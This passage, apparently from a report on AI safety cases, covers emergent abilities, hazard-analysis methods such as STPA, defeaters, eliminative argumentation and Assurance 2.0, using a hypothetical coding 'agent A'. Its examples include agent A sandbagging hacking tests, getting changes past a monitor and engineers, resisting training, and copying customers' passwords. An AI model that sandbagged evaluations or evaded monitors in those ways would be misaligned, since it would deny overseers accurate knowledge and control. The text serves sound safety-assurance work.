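### The dispute over sudden emergence

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion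 parameters without the major change of architecture they had proposed.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the model's underlying predictions improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is *p*^10. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Someone who sees only the final score will think the ability appeared suddenly.

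Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, a smoother measure, improved even in small models whose scores were near random. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where partly correct answers are not an issue, and they could not use the smoother measure to predict when a jump would come. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a counterexample to the mirage explanation. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, regardless of how its answers are scored.

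For a safety case, the two sides differ less than they seem to. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps is like a ten-symbol answer that must be entirely correct, because completing only nine steps does no damage. The risk can therefore rise sharply even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. Tracking those skills would give a company early warning, but only if it had thought of the attack and was measuring the right ones.

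Research has since turned to when abilities appear during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier parts of a text to attend to. The study builds on an earlier finding that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on their random starting values. If the same is true of much larger models, agent A's company can't assume that a retrained agent A will have the same abilities as the one it tested.

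Other work shows that the timing can be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied when 30 small language models with identical configurations acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A model first forms a component that looks back at the previous token (a word or piece of a word). The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave 975 training steps' warning, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the overall training error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

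This is real progress on forecasting, and it weakens the claim that emergence is unpredictable in principle. But it applies to named abilities with known precursors in small models, so forecasters can use it to predict when a listed ability will arrive, not to identify abilities missing from the list.

### Catch-all branches and systematic searches

The simplest repair is to add a branch for everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby show how this could work when an assessor puts numbers on confidence. Suppose that 60% of the concern about a system relates to hazard 1 alone, 30% to hazard 2 alone and 10% to everything else. The assessor has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims. The weighted average is:

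(0.90 × 0.60) + (0.95 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 90.5%

The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence that the division is complete, say 99%, to get 89.6%.

The result depends on the 10% weight and the 80% confidence given to "everything else", both of which are hard to justify. If the weights were 30% for hazard 1, 20% for hazard 2 and 50% for everything else, and the assessor had only 20% confidence in the last branch, the average would fall to 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that these figures are subjective judgements. A catch-all branch makes the argument valid and shows the reader where the uncertainty is, but the claim inside it still needs support from something that works against dangers nobody has named, such as a limit on what the system can reach.

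The next repair is to search more systematically. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier AI companies described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which people already use in aviation, rail and defence. It has four stages:

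1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows each command and the feedback that comes back.
3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
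4. They work out what could cause each of these unsafe commands.

One command in agent A's case is an engineer's approval of a change. In stage 3, the analysts would notice that an engineer might approve a harmful change, or approve a change after the software has already gone to customers. They can notice this without knowing which trick agent A might use to get approval. STPA therefore suits open-ended capabilities better than a list of tricks does, because many unknown causes can lead to the same unsafe approval.

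There is some evidence that STPA finds problems. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and more. They also claim that it can help analysts identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and even that it ensures the analysis includes all potential causes of a loss.

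The last claim is too strong, because a method that finds more than another can still miss things. The analysts can ask the four questions only about commands on their diagram, and if agent A has a way of passing information that nobody knows about, the diagram won't include it. Mylius claims only that STPA can help check the coverage of a safety case. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and reward, states that it can't guarantee finding every scenario and may miss rare ones. In that version, experts also have to divide the system's job into subtasks by hand.

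This limit also applies outside AI. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, found that existing hazard analysis techniques tend to ignore uncertainties analysts are unaware of.

A systematic list can still improve an argument that began without one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined an argument that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers were surprised that the argument did not start from a list of hazards, which safety engineers normally make first. They considered the problem solved in the complete safety case, which divided the claim by risk pathway and added controls for those pathways. This answers the criticism that nobody had looked for hazards systematically, but it doesn't establish that the list of pathways is complete.

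Lee and colleagues propose "discovery-driven" safety cases, in which developers keep testing and revise the claims after each discovery. This is better than a fixed list, but the harm may come before the discovery. Goemans and colleagues' plan to monitor for new attacks has the same problem. Each version still needs a side-claim for the period in which people rely on it.

### Precursors, limits on access and representative samples

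An author can also try to cover the unlisted pathways without naming them, for example by finding an ability that every pathway requires. If a company could show that every pathway requires this ability and that the model lacks it, it would rule out all the pathways, including those nobody has thought of, and would not need a list.

To show that every pathway to severe harm requires P, the author has to know something about all pathways, which was the original problem. Google DeepMind relied on a precursor claim of this kind in a published safety case, and reviewers have since described counterexamples. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether a task requires P, as with the retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers. But that task is precisely defined, unlike "causing severe harm", and a person or another program might supply the ability that the model lacks.

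Howe's experiments included ten training runs set up so that the models could not acquire induction. The simple precursor appeared in every run, giving a false alarm each time, while a more elaborate rule that combined several signs gave none. A false alarm wastes a developer's time and money, but the dangerous error for a safety case is finding no precursor in a model that has the ability. These runs can't reveal that error because their models could not acquire the ability.

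The company can instead limit what the system can access or change. Engineers often define operating limits within which a system stays safe and add separate equipment, called a guard, to keep it there. Bloomfield and Rushby cite nuclear plants, where the protection system enforces limits on pressure, temperature and flow, so the operators don't need detailed measurements of the core. For agent A, the company could remove internet access, withhold the passwords to customers' systems and let the agent change only certain files.

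This replaces an open-ended list with a much shorter one. Nobody can list everything agent A can do, but the company can list the connections between agent A and the rest of the world, because it built them. An unknown ability to attack power stations matters less if the agent has no connection to one.

The list of connections can also be wrong, because software has faults and a capable agent may find a connection that the company didn't know about. Some connections have to stay open for the agent to be useful. For agent A, the main one is the code it writes, which goes into products and runs on other people's machines. The company has to check that code, and how well it can do so depends on what agent A can hide.

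Limits are also much harder to set for a general-purpose model. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because the software's safety depends on where it is used. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build applications on a general-purpose model must do most of the hazard analysis. The model's developer can make only general claims and should ask those companies which claims would be useful to them.

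Some authors claim that the pathways they analysed are representative of the rest. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, examine a set of representative pathways. The claim could mean that any defence that stops these pathways would also stop the others. That argument is reasonable if the others depend on the same steps, but the author has to explain why they do.

"Representative" could also have its statistical meaning, that a sample reflects the population it came from, but nobody can draw a random sample of unlisted pathways. In their report on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the set of concerns about a claim as a space of possibilities, "not a population from which we sample". Records of past incidents have a similar weakness. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracted public attention, and that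 some kinds of incident have not happened yet.

Agent A's two million session logs are a better sample because they record the effects of every pathway, listed or not, provided that someone would have noticed the harm. They still support much less than the company needs. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the highest rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. With no severe incidents in two million sessions, that rate is 1.5 per million sessions. At that rate, another two million sessions would produce an average of three severe incidents. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any severe incident in those sessions is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about six billion past sessions without one, and future sessions would have to resemble the past ones.

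### When someone is looking for the gap

In ordinary safety engineering, an omitted hazard occurs by chance. If an inspector forgets a weld on a tank, moisture may or may not reach it. Critics of AI safety cases object that the main dangers of AI involve an adversary, either a person who wants to misuse the model or the model itself, that will search for whatever the safety case left out.

This undermines the calculation with ten pathways. The figure of 1 in 1,000 for the remainder treated the unlisted pathways like equipment failures, with a fixed chance of occurring. Suppose instead that a public model's defences have a gap, and that each of 100,000 hostile users independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or more than 99.99%, and that person can then tell the others. The probabilities also depend on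 the defences, because blocking the ten listed pathways gives attackers more reason to look for an eleventh. A published safety case could help attackers by showing which pathways the company considered.

A model working against its developer could keep a dangerous ability off the list by sandbagging in tests. If it ran in many sessions, it could also try many times.

Security engineers assume an attacker with stated skills and resources and ask whether the defences would hold against that attacker's best attack. Some industries specify in advance which attacks a system must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the financial sector uses such "design basis threats". An AI developer can ask a red team to search for gaps in the same way, but if the attacker is a very capable model, it may be impossible to show that the red team is as good at finding them as the model is.

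The objection is a good reason to distrust any argument that treats an unlisted pathway as a rare accident, but it doesn't invalidate every decomposition. An attacker can't find a third possibility between "an engineer read the change" and "no engineer read the change", though they can try to deceive the engineer. Adversaries weaken arguments that depend on an empirical list more than those that depend on what the system can physically reach.

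Defenders of top-down arguments can reply that the alternatives have the same coverage problem. Starting from doubts is almost exactly equivalent to starting from subclaims. Suppose that a system is safe if and only if C1, C2 and C3 are all true. Then it is unsafe if and only if at least one of them is false. Ruling out these three reasons for thinking the system unsafe is the same as establishing the three subclaims, so a fourth condition missing from one list is also missing from the other. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which they say nobody can ever declare perfect. They leave the question of how to search systematically to separate work.

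Evidence sets have gaps too. If an agent's logs don't show which files it read, reviewers can't tell from those logs whether it read the wrong ones.

The reply shows that a safety argument needs a side-claim about coverage wherever it starts, but some starting points may still be more likely than others to expose a gap. Evidence can contain traces of a pathway that nobody had imagined, such as an unexplained connection in a log. A reviewer can also record a doubt before being able to say what is wrong. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can record a defeater simply because something seems to be missing, and the claim it challenges counts as unsupported until someone has investigated.

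## Starting from doubt with defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Some authors begin with doubt because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. The safety literature's best-known example of this confirmation bias is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft.

### The Nimrod crash and Leveson's criticism

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, traces the risk to design changes that began in the 1960s.

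The Nimrod's manufacturers had finished a safety case for the aircraft about eighteen months before the crash. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Agent A's company could make the same assumption about Agent A after two million sessions without a severe incident.

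Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases generally argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" and warned that GSN can have the same effect, because the author starts from the goal of showing the system is safe. Writing down doubts also does little good if nobody checks which ones remain open. Officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case even though it left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

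Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her criticisms and notes that they echo the Nimrod findings. In a mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised her suggestion that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging it. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from it. His question is reasonable and suggests that training and incentives may limit the bias.

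The Nimrod is only one example, and its safety case had other faults. The manufacturers wrote it without the crews and engineers who used the aircraft, few of whom knew the safety case existed. The crash shows that confirmation bias can ruin a safety case, but not how often it does. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them under the name "risk cases", to remind authors to manage risk, not assume safety.

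### Three kinds of defeater

The vocabulary for recording doubts comes from the study of defeasible reasoning. An argument is defeasible if it gives good reason to believe its conclusion but new information could overturn it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write such an argument in this form:

if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions, or defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions.

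In the 1970s and 1980s the philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that attack a conclusion from defeaters that attack the step leading to it. Henry Prakken later drew attention to those that attack the premises. Suppose that agent A failed a set of hacking tests, and that its company concludes that agent A can't break into a well-defended network. A reviewer could raise a defeater of each kind:

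- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, agent A may have broken into a well-defended network last week. If it did, the claim is false, whatever the tests found.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, the testers may have given agent A one hour per task, when a real attacker could leave it running for a month. The test result is accurate, but it doesn't justify the claim.
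- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the testers may have run an older version of agent A by mistake. The company then has no test result for the current version, though the claim could still be true.

Sandbagging is an undercutting defeater. If agent A failed on purpose, its score doesn't measure its ability, so the company still doesn't know whether the agent could break into the network.

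Each kind of defeater calls for a different investigation. The company has to look for real break-ins to address the rebutting defeater, run longer tests to address the undercutting one, and check its records to address the undermining one. If it finds evidence against the claim, it can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the new evidence is mistaken, or accept less confidence, as Goodenough (2015) describes in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*. For example, it might restrict its claim to say only that agent A can't break in within an hour, and then stop every session after an hour.

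### How eliminative argumentation works

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, turned these ideas into a method. They took its principle from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. They first called the method eliminative induction and later renamed it eliminative argumentation.

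The writer of a safety case draws a "confidence map" with four elements: claims, evidence, defeaters and inference rules. An inference rule states the general principle behind a step in the argument, such as "if a model fails these tests, it can't break into a well-defended network". Safety cases often leave these rules unstated, but writing them down lets reviewers challenge them.

The author works through the map as follows:

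1. State a claim.
2. Ask what would show that the claim is false, and write each answer as a rebutting defeater that begins with "Unless".
3. Find evidence that would eliminate each of these defeaters.
4. Ask how that evidence could be wrong, and write each answer as an undermining defeater that begins with "But".
5. Write the inference rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and ask when it would fail. Each answer is an undercutting defeater, which also begins with "Unless".
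6. Repeat the process for any defeater that needs an argument of its own.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence: the experts may have reviewed an old design or followed a poor process, the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions in those trials may have been untypical. They treat the first four doubts as eliminated and leave open the two about users and conditions.

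An author could raise doubts forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt is credible, which is a matter of judgement. A deductive proof is a firmer stopping point, because a rule that is true by logic has no exceptions. Later users of the method added two labels for doubts they had not eliminated: "residual" for doubts the author accepts, and "undeveloped" for doubts nobody has answered yet.

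In this method, evidence counts only if it eliminates a doubt. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt, another 15,000 add nothing, a surprising consequence that Goodenough and colleagues accept. For the extra tests to count, the argument's author would have to make a stronger claim.

### Counting eliminated doubts

If an author has identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, the confidence in the claim is *i*|*n*, which readers should pronounce "*i* out of *n*". The keypad claim scores 4|6. A confidence map for agent A's claim about well-defended networks might contain these doubts:

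| Doubt | Kind | What the company did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless agent A has already broken into such a network | Rebutting | Searched the logs and asked its red team | Eliminated |
| But the testers ran an older version | Undermining | Checked the version records | Eliminated |
| Unless the testers gave agent A too little time or poor tools | Undercutting | Repeated the tests with more time and better tools | Eliminated |
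| Unless agent A failed on purpose | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Open |

The score is 3|4. A reviewer then points out that too little time and poor tools are separate doubts. The company has eliminated both, so the score becomes 4|5. Another reviewer counts time and tools as one doubt but splits the doubt that is still open, because agent A might have failed on purpose after recognising the test, or someone might have trained it to fail such tests. That makes the score 3|5. A manager who misread these scores as percentages would see 75%, 80% and 60%, although nobody had learned anything new about agent A.

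Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their own example, a small program with four blocks of code and two paths through them. One successful test runs three blocks and covers one path, so the score is 3|4 if the author argues block by block and 1|2 if the author argues path by path. They conclude that nobody should compare scores from different arguments. In their keypad paper they add that the number of remaining doubts matters more than *n*. But that number also depends on wording (splitting the open doubt about agent A raised it from one to two), so the list of open doubts is more useful than any count of them.

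The score also isn't a probability. A score of 0|4 means that the author hasn't eliminated any of the four doubts, not that the claim is false. Suppose that each of the program's four blocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that would show up whenever the block ran. The chance that the program has no such error is 0.999^4, or 99.6%, before anyone tests it. The successful test raises this to 99.9%, while the score rises from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the score better explains why the test was worth running. But a board deciding whether to use agent A needs to know how likely severe harm is, and the score doesn't measure that. Goodenough and colleagues suggest writing the probability into the claim, for example that the system is safe with 99.99% probability, and then looking for reasons to doubt that claim.

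A simple count also gives a likely doubt and a far-fetched one equal weight, a problem Goodenough and colleagues left for later work. This matters because people disagree about whether eliminating a doubt should add any confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views. One is that the argument returns to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. The other is that the author deserves extra credit for finding and resolving it. The second view is sensible when the doubt could well have been true, but an author can exploit it by inventing silly doubts and dismissing them, which would also move agent A's score from 3|4 to 4|5.

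### What practitioners found

The clearest account of the method's benefits comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. QNX had written safety cases for the system in 2010 and in each year from 2012 to 2016, and external auditors had accepted them all. For the 2018 certification, QNX added eliminative argumentation to GSN. Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that this uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some took time to fix, so QNX sent the certification body thirteen formal requests, acknowledging a problem in each and setting out a plan to solve it.

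Hobbs attributes much of this to a change in the questions. QNX had previously asked its programmers whether they followed a rule to publish the results of an automatic code check with every change. They said they did, and an audit of a random sample of changes supported this. When QNX asked whether they could think of any occasion when someone had not followed the rule, some said that programmers didn't always repeat the check after revising a change. They had been uneasy about this for some time but hadn't thought it serious enough to report. QNX found in the same way that it sometimes sent customers its list of safety-related bugs late, and that the faults it introduced in tests didn't fully represent real ones.

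This is good evidence that asking for exceptions brings out things people already know, but weaker evidence that the method makes products safer. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes, and there was no comparison with a team that spent the same time on another method.

In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of the Canadian company Critical Systems Labs described using the method on real systems, and Bloomfield and colleagues count that work as a success. Diemert and Joyce also contributed to a public example for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. If the particle beams become unstable, its protection system has to remove them within 400 microseconds, before they damage the machine. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, reports that four safety engineers with no prior knowledge of the system built the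 argument in about three months, with about 92 person-days of work. The argument has 509 nodes, 105 of them defeaters. Ten of the defeaters exposed risks that nobody had dealt with, and CERN's experts confirmed them. This is impressive because skilled staff had worked on the protection system for more than ten years, although careful outsiders might have found the same risks with another method.

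Millet and colleagues also say that unresolved doubts help them explain risks to managers, regulators and customers, citing earlier work by Diemert and Joyce. A conventional case that concludes that "the system is acceptably safe" may give these readers less to discuss. However, Critical Systems Labs also makes the software the team used, so it has an interest in the method's success.

Practitioners have changed eliminative argumentation as they used it. The original method did not let an author support a claim with subclaims. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) allows subclaims because they are useful for complex claims. The CERN argument starts by dividing its top claim among four subsystems, and the engineers then raise doubts within each part. In practice, eliminative argumentation can therefore look much like a top-down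 argument that also records doubts.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The three most common ways of assessing confidence were defeaters, peer review and checklists. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods. They described barriers to assessing confidence, including extra work, poor guidance and results that depend on personal judgement. The researchers recruited people from their own professional networks, and Diemert promotes the use of defeaters, so the method may be less common elsewhere.

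### Testing the method's premises

An eliminative argument has three premises: the author identified every reason the claim could be false, the evidence eliminated each of them, and eliminating them supports the claim.

The argument depends on the premise that the author identified every doubt. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that a list of doubts can be incomplete, just as a list of subclaims can. Their answer is to argue that experienced people searched systematically, and to tell readers that some doubt remains. The *i*|*n* score doesn't reflect how hard anyone searched. An author who thinks of one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1, which counts as total confidence under the method, while an author who finds twenty and eliminates nineteen scores 19|20.

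QNX's way of asking questions can improve the search. Agent A's company could ask its engineers whether they have ever seen the agent do something they couldn't explain. This may reveal a capability that an engineer noticed and didn't report, but not one that nobody has seen.

The premise that the evidence eliminated each doubt is rarely certain either. Diemert and colleagues prefer to say that an author "resolves" a doubt, meaning makes it small enough to accept. Small doubts can add up. If a company has resolved ten independent doubts and is 95% sure about each one, the chance that it is right about all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, yet the score is 10|10. The claim might still be true if the company were wrong about one, because an undercutting or undermining defeater removes support for a claim without making it false.

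Confirmation bias can also return at this stage, because the person who decides that a doubt is small enough to close may want the system to pass. To eliminate the doubt that agent A failed its tests on purpose, the company might train agent A on the tasks and show that it still fails. A hopeful author would stop there, without asking whether agent A could have resisted the training. Someone other than the author should therefore decide when to close a doubt.

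Eliminating doubts supports a claim only if someone knows enough to raise good ones. A person who knows nothing about networks can't say how agent A might break into one, but that is no reason to think the agent can't do it. The company also needs positive evidence, such as agent A failing tests that a capable agent would pass.

There is a logical trap here too. An author who starts from doubt often turns a positive case for "the system is safe" into a negative case that tries to refute "the system is unsafe". Assurance 2.0, for example, allows this with a defeater that is the exact negation of a claim. Suppose that a company has shown that agent A will not cause severe harm (S) if an engineer reads every change (A) and the agent has no internet access (B):

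(A and B) → S

An author might turn this into a negative case:

(not A or not B) → not S

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this step is generally invalid. It commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, inferring from "if P then Q" that if P is false, Q is false too. Agent A might do no harm even if nobody read its changes. The negative case is valid only if agent A is safe *if and only if* claims A and B are both true. Otherwise, a failure of either claim removes the company's argument for safety but doesn't show that agent A is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat a claim as unsupported, rather than false, when one of its subclaims is false.

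That mistake makes a company too cautious, but the same fallacy can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose that a reviewer names two events, D1 and D2, either of which would lead to severe harm:

(D1 or D2) → not S

The company shows that neither event can happen and concludes that agent A is safe. This argument denies the antecedent again, because a third event could cause the harm. The company needs a side-claim that severe harm cannot occur in any other way.

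Finally, the method still begins with a claim. Goodenough and colleagues contrast it with a criminal investigation, in which detectives ask which of several suspects the evidence best supports. The author of an assurance case states a single claim and gathers evidence about it, so the wording of the claim determines which facts count as doubts. Agent A's company claims that the agent will not cause severe harm through the software it writes. If an engineer noticed agent A copying customers' passwords into its own notes, the engineer could follow the method correctly without recording this, because it would not contradict the claim.

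## Assurance 2.0 and the goal of indefeasible confidence

Under Assurance 2.0, the engineer who noticed agent A copying customers' passwords would have a place to record it. An Assurance 2.0 case contains a positive argument that runs from a top claim down to the evidence, and anyone can attach a defeater to any part of it, even one that doesn't contradict the top claim. The engineer could attach a defeater to the step that defines "severe harm", noting that the definition leaves out stolen passwords.

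Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International proposed the method in 2020. In *Assurance 2.0* they observe that assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but struggled with autonomous systems that use machine learning. They therefore demand more rigour. Anyone writing a case should explain in plain language why each step holds, make the reasoning as close to a logical proof as they can, and search systematically for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby later worked with Honeywell and other partners to develop Clarissa/ASCE, a software tool for drawing such arguments and checking their structure.

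Assurance 2.0 aims for indefeasible confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call an argument indefeasible if its support is so compelling, and its authors have answered objections so thoroughly, that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the authors must have identified them and judged that they don't matter. Authors can also use this criterion to decide when to stop looking for doubts.

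### Five kinds of step

In most notations an author can give a step any form. Bloomfield and Rushby think this leaves authors with a "bewilderment of choice", so they allow only five kinds of step, which they call blocks:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. Agent A's company might replace "agent A will not cause severe harm" with "version 3 of agent A, in six months of internal use, will not write code that exposes customers' data or stops their systems for more than a day".
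- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. The company might argue that the agent its engineers use lacks an ability because the copy that the testers examined lacks it.
- Decomposition divides a claim over a set, such as hazards, components or periods of time.
- Calculation derives a number in one claim from numbers in others. If the monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful changes, and engineers miss 1 in 20 of those, then 1 in 2,000 gets past both.
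- Evidence incorporation connects a test report or other evidence to a claim that describes it.

A typical argument starts with concretion and moves through substitutions to more detailed claims. It divides where necessary and ends in evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, which means that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. Authors of other assurance cases often settle for subclaims that strongly suggest the claim above. Suppose that subclaim S suggests claim C but doesn't guarantee it. Then either the step is mistaken or there is some missing condition M for which

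(S and M) → C

An author who leaves M out hides a doubt in the argument, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather the author find M and state it, often as a side-claim. In the calculation above, the side-claim is that the company measured the engineers' 1 in 20 on changes the monitor had missed. If the company measured it on ordinary changes, the figure could be far too low, because a trick that gets past the monitor may also get past the engineers.

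Bloomfield and Rushby call this style of reasoning natural language deductivism. The term began as a criticism, since people don't usually argue this way, but they adopted it "with pride". The reasoning has the form of a proof, but its premises and conclusion are only plausible, not certain. They tolerate non-deductive steps if the argument's author can't avoid them, marks them and deals with the doubt openly.

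### Reusable theories

Many steps in an argument depend on specialist knowledge, and explaining it within the argument would make the argument hard to follow. Bloomfield and Rushby put this knowledge into separate documents called theories. A theory explains a method, why it works and when it applies, and it may include a template argument for authors to fill in.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, illustrate this with a teenager, Jon, who asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. An earlier tutorial by Holloway supported the claim that Tim is a safe driver with four subclaims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Jon's father could believe all four and still wonder whether they are the right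 four. Bloomfield and Rushby would have road-safety specialists use accident data to develop a theory of young men's driving that answers this question. The argument about Tim would then cite the theory and show that it applies to him.

Reviewers can examine a widely used theory once and then rely on it in many cases. They must still check that it suits each system, so a template can include preconditions. For example, a template for checking requirements written in one notation is useless if the engineers used another. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

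### Validity, soundness and indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby apply three tests to a finished argument:

- The argument is valid if its parts fit together. There is a single top claim, every claim that a step relies on has support or is a declared assumption, and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. Software can check this without understanding what the claims mean.
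- Soundness also requires true premises. Nobody can know for certain that they are true, so people read the explanation for each step and judge whether the claims below really establish the claim above. They also judge whether the evidence is strong enough.
- A sound argument is indefeasibly sound if that judgement is so well founded that no credible new information would change it.

Clarissa/ASCE treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records why a reviewer disagrees. But an argument nobody has read looks the same in the software as one that expert reviewers could not fault. The software also treats assumptions as true, so if agent A's company marked "we have listed every risk pathway" as an assumption, the software would accept it.

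The result is therefore only as good as the review. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they give their decision and show that they understand the system. Under one suggested heading, assessors identify evidence that could disprove the case, and an assessor who can't think of any has probably not looked hard enough.

### How a defeater changes the argument above it

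Each claim is marked true, false or unsupported. In an ordinary step, the parent claim is true if all its subclaims and the side-claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, even if a subclaim is false.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish exploratory defeaters from exact ones. An exploratory defeater raises any kind of concern about any part of the argument. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, and that claim must have no argument of its own. The two kinds affect a claim differently:

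| Status of the defeater | Claim challenged by an exploratory defeater | Claim challenged by an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| False | Keeps the status it would have without the defeater | True |
| True | Unsupported | False |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A defeater that points to a step or an item of evidence affects the claim that step or evidence supports, and in turn the claims above it in the argument.

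Suppose agent A failed 40 hacking tasks, and its company concludes that it can't break into a well-defended network. The top claim depends on that conclusion. A reviewer attaches the exploratory defeater "agent A may have failed on purpose" to the step from the failures to the conclusion. Nobody has investigated yet, so the defeater is unsupported. The claim that agent A failed 40 tasks is still true, but the claim about networks becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, however strong the rest of the argument is.

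If the company investigates and finds that agent A did hold back, the defeater becomes true. The top claim remains unsupported, as it was before the investigation, but the company now has to change the argument or the system instead of just finishing the investigation. A manager who looks only at the top claim can't tell these two situations apart.

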